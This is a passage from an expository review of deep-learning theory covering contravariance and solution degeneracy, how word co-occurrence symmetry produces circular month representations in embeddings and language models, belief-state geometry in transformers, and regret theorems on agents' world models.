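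The task matters as well as the images. Suppose someone labels each photograph with the last digit of its encrypted version. The photographs are as natural as before, but we shouldn't expect any network to learn the labels. *Why and When Can Deep—but Not Shallow—Networks Avoid the Curse* (2016), a review of the mathematics of deep networks, raises a similar doubt. Physics does not make every question about the physical world local, and local methods may just be good enough for the questions that mattered in evolution. The thesis *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) still treats locality and compositionality, the building of complex things from simpler parts, as the two key principles of deep learning.

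### One peak or many

To explain a trained network by its constraints, we need to know how similar the good solutions to its task are. Cao and Yamins picture every setting of the weights as a point on a landscape whose height is performance on the task. If all fairly good solutions lie near a single peak, then any system that does the task well had to turn out much as it did. If there are many peaks far apart, the solution we observe is mostly a historical accident, and the task explains only why it works.

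They think that recognising objects is close to having one peak. Their evidence comes from *convolutional networks*, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. Researchers trained such networks only to label photographs, then used the activity of the networks' units to predict recordings from several visual areas of monkeys' brains. Early layers best predicted early areas, and later layers best predicted later ones.

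Cao and Yamins support their interpretation with a "no-miracles" argument, which philosophers use to defend the truth of scientific theories. They argue that if the task and the type of network were the wrong constraints, the inner layers could predict brain activity so well only by an extraordinary coincidence. The philosopher Colin Howson objected that such arguments assume, without proof, that a false theory would rarely succeed. Cao and Yamins reply that this assumption can be tested here. Untrained networks, shallower networks and mismatched layers all made worse predictions.

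This reply is only partly convincing. Even if untrained networks predict brain activity less well than trained ones, *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) acknowledges that those with successful designs often predict it well above chance. Some of the match must therefore come from the network's design rather than the task. The no-miracles argument supports the two constraints together but doesn't show how much each contributes.

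Cao and Yamins also accept that similarity can have other causes. Related species may share a structure because they inherited it, even if other structures would have worked. We can check for this in networks by training again from a new random start.

### Do harder tasks leave fewer solutions?

According to Cao and Yamins's *contravariance principle*, the harder the task, the fewer the solutions, so the more similar any two solutions are likely to be. Many quite different networks can tell two simple shapes apart on a plain grey background, but far fewer can sort real photographs into a thousand categories. Cao and Yamins therefore advise neuroscientists to study difficult, realistic tasks instead of simplified ones, which may have many irrelevant solutions.

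They define task A as harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B. It follows that A can't have more solutions than B. They call this principle a tautology, and in this form no experiment could show it to be false. But the definition does not cover their own example, in which sorting photographs is the harder task, because a network that sorts photographs may not be able to tell a triangle from a square on a grey background.

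Solutions to the harder task also need not be more alike. Suppose any weight between 0 and 1 solves the easy task, and only 0.1 and 0.9 solve the hard one. The hard task has fewer solutions, but they differ by 0.8, while two randomly chosen solutions to the easy task differ by 0.33 on average. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026), a paper on the control of movement, raises this objection and concludes that only measurement can settle the question.

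We can test the principle by ranking tasks by difficulty in advance and comparing networks trained separately on each. It would be false if networks trained on harder tasks were less alike. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, ran this test on 3,400 *recurrent networks*, which feed their activity back into themselves and so can remember. In one of the four tasks, the network had to remember the last signal it received on each of several channels, and they made this task harder by adding channels. The added channels meet Cao and Yamins's definition of a harder task, since a network that can remember three signals can also remember two.

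They trained 50 networks from different random starts on each version and stopped each network at about the same loss. They then compared the networks' dynamics (how activity changes over time), their weights, and their performance on trials or delays twice as long as those in training. They also varied three other factors, including *feature learning*, or how far training changes a network's initial random features. The table shows whether increasing each factor made networks more or less alike.

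| Increase in | Dynamics | Weights | Performance on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Network size | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalties favouring simpler weights | More alike | More alike | More alike |

The results for task complexity support the principle for dynamics but contradict it for weights. This is probably because a harder task forces weights to move further from where they started, and networks that start in different places end up further apart. The dynamics also differed between networks, on average by about ten times as much as the same method found between two samples from one network.

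When Huang and colleagues compared patterns of activity without considering how they change over time, the four factors had no uniform effect. They argue that networks should be compared by their dynamics, because recurrent networks compute by changing over time. This is reasonable, but the principle still holds for only some measures of similarity. Anyone who explains networks by their constraints should therefore specify which property they expect the networks to share.

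Cao and Yamins recommend networks just large enough for the task because, they argue, a smaller class contains fewer solutions. This recommendation is in tension with Huang and colleagues' finding that larger networks agreed more, as long as the strength of feature learning stayed the same. A larger class must contain more solutions, so training must be choosing from a narrower range of them. If training strongly prefers some solutions to others, counting the solutions in F is not enough to predict how much networks will agree.

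Other experiments show how much solutions can vary. In *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021), eight types of solution accounted for only 69% of one set of 400 networks. All the solutions may still share some properties. The networks in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) learned to switch between rhythms in several ways, but the units that produced the slow theta rhythm remained largely independent of the other units in nearly every training run. The task may explain this independence even though it doesn't explain the rest of the structure.

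Yamins and Nayebi have since tried to replace the tautology with theorems. They say two networks match weakly in a layer if a linear formula, which may mix units together, can convert one network's activity into the other's. The match is strong if single units correspond, apart from scale. Yamins and Nayebi prove that if two networks match weakly in two successive layers, the units that matter to the task must match strongly in the earlier layer. In the type of network described at the start, a unit's output is flat for inputs below zero and slopes for inputs above it, so it bends at zero. A linear formula can't add or remove a bend, so the later layers can match only if both networks have their bends in the same places, which requires their units to correspond.

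This lets us define difficulty more usefully as the smallest number $m$ of units that a layer must use for any network to solve the task. If the layer has $d$ units, the fraction that match units in the other network is at least $m/d$. For example, if a task needs at least 80 units in a layer of 100, at least 80% of the layer's units have counterparts in the other network.

Another theorem shows that a weak match in the final layer alone implies strong matches in all the earlier layers. It assumes that both networks are minimal, which roughly means that no layer contains redundant units, and it may not hold for certain rare combinations of weights. Yamins and Nayebi don't know whether real networks and brains are minimal, or whether training tends to avoid those combinations. They suggest that the different weights in Huang and colleagues' networks reflect reordered units, changes of scale,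 and redundant or unused units. Reordering can't be the reason, because Huang and colleagues' measure already allowed for it. If the reason is redundant units, those networks were not minimal and the theorem does not apply to them.

### Which facts about the data matter?

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe a learning system by its architecture, data, task and learning rule, which correspond closely to F, D, L and training. They point out that all four can be inspected. They want a theory of the training process, which they call "learning mechanics", so that they can calculate where training goes instead of assuming that it reaches a near-minimiser.

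The data are the hardest ingredient to describe, because researchers can read every training example and still lack a short description of the distribution. The data must nevertheless have some regularity, because no learning method can generalise on completely arbitrary data (the *no-free-lunch theorem*). If the same kind of network learns from photographs, speech and text, these sources must share features that it can use.

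Simon and colleagues list several candidates for structure that different datasets share. Images and sounds have similar statistics at different scales, and a few active components can describe them well, as Olshausen and Field found for photographs. In text, word frequencies follow *Zipf's law*: the second most common word appears about half as often as the most common, the third about a third as often, and so on. Both images and text have parts made of smaller parts. Such shared structure may also explain why networks trained on different data sometimes develop similar representations, although Simon and colleagues caution that the apparent similarity depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

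A regularity can be widespread without explaining much. Hitting typewriter keys at random, including the space bar, also produces "words" whose frequencies roughly follow a law like Zipf's. A network trained on those pages could learn only how often each key comes up. To use Zipf's law as a constraint that explains a language model, we would have to show that text with different word frequencies, but otherwise the same, would have produced a different network.

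## Can regularities in text predict the shape of a language model's representations?

Counts of which words occur near each other are better suited than Zipf's law to explaining a network, because we can work out how different counts would have changed the result. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) use such counts to derive the shapes that representations of months, years and places form inside language models.

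### Circles, curves and maps

To see how a model represents the months, researchers run it on each month's name and record the activations. Each recording is a long list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with many dimensions. Researchers then plot the points along their *principal components*, the directions in which they spread out most.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Joshua Engels and colleagues found that the days of the week and the months of the year form circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Historical years form a curve that ripples in further dimensions, and places form something like a map. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark read latitudes, longitudes and dates from the Llama-2 models using *linear probes*, which are weighted sums of a model's activations. Researchers later fitted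 curves and surfaces to representations in one of the same models, using the release dates of 29,503 songs, books and films and the positions of 17,381 places in the United States (*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, 2026).

A model represents the months similarly to one another, which is unsurprising. The forum post *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues that the interesting finding is that these representations lie on a circle in calendar order.

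### From word counts to waves

Karkada and colleagues start with *word embeddings*, which are much simpler than language models. A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, and it stays the same wherever the word appears. Methods such as word2vec learn embeddings only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. The normalised co-occurrence of words $i$ and $j$ is

$$M^*_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)} \approx \ln\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}.$$

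$P_{ij}$ is the probability that a randomly chosen pair of nearby words consists of $i$ and $j$, and $P_i$ is the overall frequency of word $i$. If the words occurred independently, $P_{ij}$ would equal $P_iP_j$ and $M^*_{ij}$ would be 0. If they occur together 1.5 times as often as they would independently, $M^*_{ij}$ is 0.4.

To a good approximation, word2vec adjusts the embeddings until the product of any two (multiply them number by number and add up the results) is as close as possible to $M^*_{ij}$. The solution uses the *eigenvectors* of the matrix $M^*$. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that the matrix only rescales when it multiplies the list, and the *eigenvalue* is the scale factor. The embeddings are

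$$W_{i\mu} = \Phi_{i\mu}\sqrt{|\Lambda_\mu|},$$

where $W_{i\mu}$ is the $\mu$-th number in the embedding of word $i$, $\Phi_{i\mu}$ is that word's entry in the $\mu$-th eigenvector, and $\Lambda_\mu$ is the eigenvalue. An embedding with $d$ numbers keeps the $d$ eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in size. For this approximation of word2vec, we therefore know both which embeddings have the lowest loss and that training reaches them. In most applications of the general argument, we have to assume at least one of these.

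Karkada and colleagues' remaining assumption, about the environment, is that the co-occurrence of two months, relative to chance, depends only on the time between them. January and March then have the same value of $M^*$ as June and August. This property is called *translation symmetry*, because moving both months along the calendar by the same amount doesn't change $M^*$.

We can follow the consequences with four seasons. Suppose winter, spring, summer and autumn are the only words, and their matrix is

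$$M^* = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.4 & 0.1 & 0.4\\ 0.4 & 1 & 0.4 & 0.1\\ 0.1 & 0.4 & 1 & 0.4\\ 0.4 & 0.1 & 0.4 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each row is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last number moving to the front. Mathematicians call such a matrix *circulant*. Multiplying it by (1, 0, −1, 0) gives (0.9, 0, −0.9, 0), so this list is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.9. The list (0, 1, 0, −1) is another eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. The other two eigenvectors are (1, 1, 1, 1), with eigenvalue 1.9, and (1, −1, 1, −1), with eigenvalue 0.3.

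The eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.9 adds the same number to every season's embedding, so it doesn't separate them. The embedding formula gives these values for the other three:

| | First 0.9 | Second 0.9 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 0.67 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Spring | 0 | 0.67 | −0.27 |
| Summer | −0.67 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Autumn | 0 | −0.67 | −0.27 |

If we plot the first two columns against each other, the seasons lie in calendar order on a circle of radius 0.67, a quarter-turn apart. It is a circle rather than an ellipse because the two eigenvalues are equal. The last column adds a smaller zigzag above and below the circle.

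The counts determine the order. If the first row is $(1, a, b, a)$, the circle's eigenvalue is $1-b$ and the zigzag's is $1+b-2a$. The circle comes first whenever $a > b$, that is, when neighbouring seasons occur together more often than opposite ones. If $a$ and $b$ were equal, all three eigenvalues would be equal too, and the seasons would sit at the corners of a tetrahedron, equally far apart and in no order.

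When the loop has more words, the eigenvectors are waves, or *Fourier modes*. Every position on the loop is alike, so multiplying a wave by the matrix changes only its height, not its wavelength or the positions of its peaks. In the example, (1, 0, −1, 0) rises and falls once a year, and (1, −1, 1, −1) does so twice.

In real text, co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially with the time between two months. Karkada and colleagues show that a wave with $n$ cycles per year then has an amplitude in the embeddings proportional to

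$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2k_n^2}}, \qquad k_n = \pi n.$$

Here $k_n$ measures how closely spaced the wave's cycles are, and $\sigma$ is the time over which co-occurrence falls by a factor of about 2.7, in units where a year has length 2. The formula is exact only for a very large number of evenly spaced words. For $\sigma = 0.5$, or three months, the first three amplitudes are 0.54, 0.30 and 0.21. The yearly wave is the largest, so a plot of the first two components shows a circle. A third component adds the twice-yearly wave, which bends the circle into a saddle.

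Years form a line rather than a loop, so their waves have to fit between two ends. The first component rises from early years to late ones, and the second is high in the middle and low at both ends. Plotted against each other, they form a horseshoe. Shorter waves with smaller amplitudes produce the ripples. For places, the waves vary in two directions, and those with the largest amplitudes change slowly across the map.

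### Checking the predictions

Karkada and colleagues counted word pairs in 3.37 million English Wikipedia articles. The counts for months closely follow the assumed pattern, except for each month's co-occurrence with itself. This exception matters little because adding the same amount to every diagonal entry raises all the eigenvalues equally, so their order stays the same.

They estimated $\sigma$ from the counts and then predicted the shape of the embeddings. If two components are waves of different lengths, plotting one against the other should give a *Lissajous curve*, the figure a pen draws when it swings sideways at one rate and up and down at another. Embeddings of the years 1700 to 2020 trace such curves, with kinks at the two world wars. So many articles discuss the war years that they are not interchangeable with other years. This supports the explanation, since the shape is distorted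 where the symmetry fails.

The derivation also explains why linear probes work. A probe that outputs the year must build a straight line out of waves, and each extra wave makes the line more accurate. Karkada and colleagues prove that the squared error should shrink at least as fast as $1/r$, where $r$ is the number of components the probe uses, so doubling the components should roughly halve the bound on the error. For places on a map, halving it takes about four times as many components. When they fitted probes to 60 of the years from 1900 to 2020, the error on those years declined as predicted, although the proof assumes that the words form a loop. On the other years, the error rose sharply when the number of components reached 60, because the probe could then fit its 60 examples exactly.

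Karkada and colleagues calculated the embeddings for these tests directly from the eigenvectors of $M^*$ rather than by training word2vec. A match therefore shows that real word counts are nearly symmetric, while the claim that training finds these embeddings rests on earlier work. They also assume at first that $M^*$ has no negative eigenvalues. On Wikipedia about half are negative, so the theory usually gets the overall size of the waves wrong, though it predicts their lengths and relative sizes correctly.

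### Removing every pair of months

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle comes only from how often months occur together. They set $M^*$ to zero for every pair of months, as if months occurred together only by chance, and calculated a 1,000-number embedding for each of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the products of their embeddings came close to the deleted values.

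The proposed reason is that many other words are linked to the seasons. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" occurs more often near "August", so each month's place in the year can still be inferred from these words. An embedding with as many numbers as there are words could reproduce the deleted values as zeros, but a smaller one has to rely on patterns that many words share.

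We can see this by adding "ski", "blossom", "beach" and "harvest" to the four seasons. Suppose each new word has the same co-occurrences as its season, so the entry for "ski" and "spring" is 0.4, and we then set all 16 entries between seasons to zero. If we keep the three largest eigenvalues, the seasons still lie on a circle, but its radius shrinks from 0.67 to 0.45. It would shrink less with more seasonal words, because the relevant eigenvalues grow with the number of such words, while deleting a 12-by-12 block of entries, none larger than 2, can't change any eigenvalue by more than 24.

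Karkada and colleagues tested this explanation too. They recovered the circle without any month pairs by using the 12 months and ten strongly seasonal words, but could not recover it with the number words "one" to "seventeen", which have no season. Adding more helper words improved the reconstruction, and seasonal words improved it faster than random ones.

The symmetry argument alone doesn't predict that the circle survives, because it derives the circle from the entries that the researchers deleted. The explanation adds the idea that many words share a signal, which comes from earlier work on analogies and was not invented to explain the months.

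### Kings and queens

In many word embeddings, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a result close to "queen". *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) traced this arithmetic to word counts, but its main theorem covers only embeddings that reproduce the counts exactly. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) derive this arithmetic by assuming that words have attributes, such as royal or female, and that each attribute multiplies a word's co-occurrences by its own factor.

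For example, suppose "gown" occurs near "man" half as often as expected by chance, a ratio of 0.5. Being royal doubles the ratio and being female triples it, so the ratio is 1 for "king", 1.5 for "woman" and 3 for "queen". "King" minus "man" plus "woman" should give the value for "queen", but with ratios it gives 1 − 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 instead of 3. With logarithms, the factors add instead of multiplying, and ln 1 − ln 0.5 + ln 1.5 is exactly ln 3. The same holds for every other context word, so the whole embeddings obey the arithmetic. On Wikipedia, embeddings based on the logarithm solved more analogies than embeddings based on the ratio.

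In 2020, Hsiao-Yu Chiang and colleagues found that analogies survive even if researchers remove every sentence that contains both words of a pair such as "king" and "queen". Korchinski and colleagues can also explain this. With 12 attributes there are 4,096 possible words, and the important eigenvalues are on the order of 4,096. Removing all the direct pairs for one attribute changes those eigenvalues by at most the order of 64. When Korchinski and colleagues removed the pairs from the Wikipedia counts, they found little loss of accuracy.

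The explanation for the months is therefore an addition to the symmetry argument, but it is well supported. Several of the same researchers had already used its central idea for a different pattern, and it correctly distinguished words that would restore the circle from words that wouldn't. The explanation also relies on the fact that the time of year affects much of what people write about, rather than on a regularity among 12 words. This is closer to the facts about the physical world that Marr used.

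### From word embeddings to language models

All the proofs concern word embeddings. To test the predictions on a language model, Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B, which has two billion parameters, prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and recorded its activations. The months formed a circle and the years an open curve, much as predicted, and the patterns for 48 US states resembled those from a model based only on distance. The match for states is looser, because the researchers chose the distance model's two settings by eye and left out Gemma's largest component. That component mainly separated states with two-token names, such as New York, from the rest.

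There are reasons to expect a match. Karkada and colleagues cite evidence that language models learn the statistics of word pairs before more complicated statistics, and that later learning builds on the word-pair statistics. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) describes how concepts can emerge as principal components of the training data in simplified models of next-token prediction. Neither proves that a full language model must represent months in a circle.

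The theory leaves out how context changes a word's representation, as "May" shows. Because "May" is also a verb, its word embedding lies off the circle, and Karkada and colleagues exclude it when they calculate the components. Gemma also misplaces "May" when the prompt is only the month's name. When the prompt identifies the word as a month, its representation moves towards the correct place over successive layers. A word embedding can't adjust in this way because the same list of numbers represents both meanings.

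The circle can also depend on the size of the network. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained networks to compress a list of the words in a passage and then rebuild the list. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) had mostly considered features that occur independently. A small network does best to spread such features apart so that they interfere little. Prieto and colleagues found that interference can help when words are correlated. "December" is evidence for "Christmas", so a network that represents them similarly can use one to help rebuild the other. Their networks arranged the months in a circle, following the correlations in the text.

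As Prieto and colleagues enlarged their network, the circle disappeared, because the network had room to represent each month separately. But in Karkada and colleagues' theory, the circle is present even in the largest embeddings. The results differ because the losses differ. Word embeddings have to reproduce the correlations themselves, whereas Prieto and colleagues' network only has to rebuild its input. The same regularity in the text can therefore have different effects on networks with different tasks.

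Similar shapes can arise without any correlations between the inputs. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to predict the direction from one US city to another, and showed it each pair of cities only once. The network still learned a map, and a linear probe fitted to some of the cities could locate the others. The network's accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when the researchers kept only the map's coordinates, and to 22% when they removed them. The map came from the task, as do the circles in networks trained on clock-like arithmetic. We therefore can't tell which constraint produced a map or a circle just by finding it in a network.

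Predicting the shape also doesn't explain how the model uses it. Engels and colleagues report that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use their circles to calculate with days and months, and that the circles represent time as continuous. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, dispute the continuity. When they moved the activations of Llama-3.1-8B around the weekday circle in equal steps at an early layer, the output changed little near each day and quickly between days. Mentioning a time of day shifted a weekday's position by at most 6.3 degrees, although neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Pushing the activations along the circle had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted.

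These results count against interpreting the gaps between the positions of the seven days as times between the days. They don't contradict the derivation, which predicts only the positions. Gupta and colleagues also cite evidence that a model can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without using that circle in its calculations.

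## What must a network keep track of in order to predict or act well?

The circle of months comes from counts of which words occur near each other. A language model also reads text in order, and it must retain something about the earlier words to predict the next one. We can work out what the model must retain if we know the process that produces the sequence.

Suppose a machine prints 1s and 0s and has two states, A and B. It prints 1 with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.3 in state B. After each symbol, it switches states with probability 0.1. This is a *hidden Markov model* because what happens next depends only on the current state, but an observer sees only the symbols.

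An ideal predictor that knows these probabilities starts by giving each state a probability of 0.5. If the machine prints a 1, state A could have produced it with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and state B with probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The machine was therefore in state A with probability 0.4/0.55, or about 0.73. It may have switched since, so the probability of A for the next step is 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.1, or about 0.68. A second 1 raises this to about 0.78. A long run of 1s never raises it above about 0.85, because the machine may have just switched.

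These probabilities are the predictor's *belief state*. The general rule for updating it is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}.$$

$\eta$ is the list of probabilities before the symbol $x$ appears, and $\eta'$ is the list afterwards. The entry of $T^{(x)}$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that a machine in state $i$ prints $x$ and moves to state $j$. The denominator adds up the entries of the numerator, so that the new probabilities sum to 1. In the example,

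$$T^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.72 & 0.08\\ 0.03 & 0.27\end{pmatrix},$$

which turns (0.5, 0.5) into (0.375, 0.175). Dividing by 0.55 gives (0.68, 0.32).

A predictor needs only the belief state. Once we know the hidden state, the earlier symbols don't help us predict the future any better, so the probability of any future sequence is its average probability across the hidden states, weighted by the belief state. Even after a thousand symbols from this machine, one number summarises everything useful about them. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) uses this property to define a belief state more generally, as any summary of the past that is as useful for predicting the future as the whole past.

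### Which differences between pasts matter

A predictor can't replace the belief state with something simpler, such as the number of 1s so far. The sequences 10 and 01 each contain one 1, but the probability of A is 0.40 after 10 and 0.51 after 01. The next symbol is therefore 1 with probability 0.50 after 10 and 0.55 after 01. A predictor that only counts 1s would give the same probability in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one.

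However, the mistake raises the predictor's loss on the next symbol by only about 0.001, from about 0.690, if it gives the average of the two probabilities both times. So only a perfect predictor has to keep every distinction between pasts that affects the future, and a predictor with nearly minimal loss could drop this one.

A network may need to distinguish histories that give the same prediction for the next symbol. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes a process that endlessly repeats three steps: a 0, a 1 and then a random symbol. A predictor that starts partway through and sees 01 can tell that the random symbol comes next. If it sees 10, the next symbol is either the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. In both cases, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But if it turns out to be 1, the symbol after that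 must be 0 following 011 and is random following 101. A predictor that had treated 01 and 10 as the same could not tell which of these predictions to make. Training on the next symbol alone can therefore force a network to retain information about the more distant future.

The argument is strict for recurrent networks, which receive each symbol once and must carry forward whatever they will need. It is weaker for a *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each position in the text, and together these lists are its *residual stream*. Each layer adds to the lists in two steps. *Attention* brings in information from earlier positions, and then a small network called an MLP processes each position separately. Since a transformer has access to earlier positions, it might recompute a distinction instead of storing it. Shai and colleagues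 therefore present it as a hypothesis that a transformer's layers, taken together, hold the belief state at each position.

### A fractal in a small transformer

Shai and colleagues tested the hypothesis on a hidden Markov model called Mess3, which has three hidden states and outputs the letters A, B and C. At each step it stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then outputs the letter matching its new state with probability 0.85 and each of the other two with probability 0.075.

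The belief state consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so we can plot it as a point in a triangle with one corner for each hidden state. The letter A moves the belief from the centre to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075), and a B after that moves it to (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). Each letter maps the whole triangle onto a smaller triangle shifted towards that letter's corner, and the next letter shrinks the result again. The beliefs a predictor can reach therefore form a fractal, a pattern that contains ever smaller, distorted copies of itself.

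Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next letter from up to ten letters of context. Its residual stream held 64 numbers at each position. They ran it on every possible input, calculated the correct belief state for each one, and fitted a linear formula to convert the 64 numbers into the three probabilities. The formula's outputs formed the fractal when plotted.

A linear formula with 64 inputs is flexible, so they checked that the fitting had not created the pattern:

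- The fractal was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually, and the fit improved as the loss fell.
- A formula fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%.
- When they shuffled which belief state belonged to which input, the formula sent every input to the centre of the triangle.

The controls show that the trained network's activations contain the belief states in linear form. They don't show that the network retains anything beyond its next-letter prediction, because in Mess3 the belief state can be calculated from that prediction. The probability that the next letter is A is always about 0.11 plus 0.66 times the belief in the first state, and the same formula links each of the other letters to its own state. Any network that predicts Mess3 well must therefore carry the belief state in some form.

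A second process makes it possible to test whether a transformer represents belief states or only next-bit predictions. The process prints two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. A predictor of this process can be in 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next bit. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between the transformer's representations of these states. Distances between the belief states accounted for 95% of the variation in the measured distances, whereas distances between the next-bit predictions accounted for only 31%. The transformer had kept distinctions that matter only for predicting later bits.

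In this experiment, however, recovering the belief states required combining the activations of all the layers. It is unsurprising that the final layer alone was not enough, since it can drop distinctions that don't affect the next bit. But a formula that uses all the layers at once can combine information that the network never brings together, so the result is weaker evidence of a single representation.

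The linear form isn't necessary either. Rick Goldstein set a transformer's weights by hand so that it predicted this process perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. In terms of the general argument, F contains a good solution without property P. The linear form in trained networks is therefore evidence about training as well as about the task.

### Attention can only add

The update rule is recursive: each new belief depends on the one before it. An attention step works differently. It adds up contributions from all the earlier positions at once, so a transformer with one layer can't apply the rule symbol by symbol. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, asked what such a network should do instead. They proposed that attention calculates

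$$\pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d}\big[\Pr(S_d \mid z_s) - \pi\big],$$

where $\pi$ is the belief before any symbols, $d$ is the current position, and $\Pr(S_d \mid z_s)$ is what the belief about the current state $S_d$ would be if the predictor had seen only the symbol $z_s$ at position $s$. Each symbol shifts the belief by itself, and the network adds up the shifts.

This goes wrong with the two-state machine. A single 1 raises the probability of A by 0.18. Because the machine may switch states at every step, the effect of an old symbol is multiplied by 0.8 each time, so the previous 1 contributes 0.15. After two 1s the sum is 0.83, although the correct belief is 0.78. After four 1s the sum is 1.04, which is too large to be a probability.

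For Mess3, the formula predicts a fractal with a different shape from the correct one. Piotrowski and colleagues found the predicted fractal in a one-layer transformer after the attention step, and the MLP then transformed it into the correct one. If $x$ is the probability of moving to each of the other states, the influence of a symbol $n$ places back should be proportional to $(1-3x)^n$. In a network trained with $x = 0.15$, the attention weights shrank to about 0.55 of their value with each place back, as predicted, and depended little on which symbols appeared.

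The formula also predicts when one attention step is not enough. If $x$ exceeds 1/3, the process usually leaves its current state, so evidence for a state now is evidence against it one step later. At $x = 0.45$ the factor is −0.35, and a symbol's influence alternates between positive and negative. Because attention weights can't be negative, networks with one *attention head*, the unit that calculates a set of attention weights, predicted such processes less well than the theory allows. Networks with two heads solved this by using one for the positive contributions and the other for the negative ones.

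This derivation combines an informational limit with a resource constraint. The process determines which beliefs a good predictor should end up with, and the network's design determines how it reaches them. However, the theory doesn't explain how the MLP corrects the sum, and the match gradually worsens when the probability that a state prints its own letter is below 0.2 or above 0.6. Piotrowski and colleagues also say that the details no longer match when the first layer has many heads.

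### Worlds made of parts

Belief states become unmanageable when a process has many parts. If five independent processes each have three states, there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and a belief about the combinations needs 242 numbers. A predictor that keeps a separate belief about each process needs only two numbers per process, or ten in total. Its predictions are just as accurate if observing the symbols never makes the state of one process informative about the state of another.

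Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks represent separate beliefs or a joint belief in *Transformers learn factored representations*. They ran five processes side by side and combined their outputs at each step into one of 432 tokens. The network received only the token's number, with nothing to indicate that it stood for five outputs. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations. Separate beliefs should need 10 dimensions to account for that much variation, and a joint belief should need 135. The five sets of dimensions were also nearly perpendicular to one another.

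The network in the main experiment had only 120 numbers per position, too few to hold the full joint belief. But networks with 480 numbers gave similar results, so lack of room can't be the whole explanation.

Shai and colleagues then added noise, replacing each token with a random one with probability $\varepsilon$. Separate beliefs are no longer sufficient, because whether a token is genuine affects the beliefs about all five processes. At every noise level they tried, the networks' representations first shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. When $\varepsilon$ was large, the representations later expanded and the predictions improved. The early solution is simpler but has a higher loss. If training had stopped at that point, a derivation that assumed the loss was near its minimum would have predicted the wrong representation.

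All this evidence comes from small artificial processes. The 2024 experiments used three to five hidden states and two or three symbols, whereas a language model's vocabulary can exceed 50,000 tokens. The 2026 experiments used more tokens, but their beliefs again correspond exactly to predictions of the next output, so they show how a network arranges information but not whether it also keeps information about later outputs. The theory can cover text if we describe it as the output of a hidden Markov model with infinitely many states. However, nobody can list those states or calculate the correct beliefs, and the beliefs would not fit into the residual stream without compression. The theory therefore doesn't yet predict a specific shape to look for in a language model.

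### What an agent's choices reveal

An *agent* chooses actions to reach goals, and its *policy* is the rule it follows to choose them. Researchers have long asked whether an agent needs a model of its environment. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", but it proves much less than the title claims. According to *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), it shows only that, under strong assumptions, a good regulator responds to each state in a fixed way. A regulator that always does the same thing meets this description, and it would be odd to call such a regulator a model of the system.

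Two recent theorems are more informative. Both use an agent's *regret*, or how far it falls short of the best possible policy. They show that low regret in enough different situations reveals facts about the environment.

The first theorem, from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), concerns agents that cope with changes to their environment. Suppose an agent decides each day whether to take an umbrella, and scores 1 if the choice suits the weather and 0 if not. The best policy is to take it when the probability of rain exceeds 0.5. We can infer the normal probability of rain, $p$, from the agent's choices alone. We tell the agent that we will make it rain with probability $q$ and otherwise leave the weather alone, so the total probability of rain is $q + (1-q)p$. If the agent starts taking the umbrella when $q$ reaches 0.375, then $p$ must be 0.2. To find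 out whether clouds cause rain, we can force a clear sky and repeat the test. If the agent now starts taking the umbrella when $q$ reaches 0.5, then rain never falls from a clear sky.

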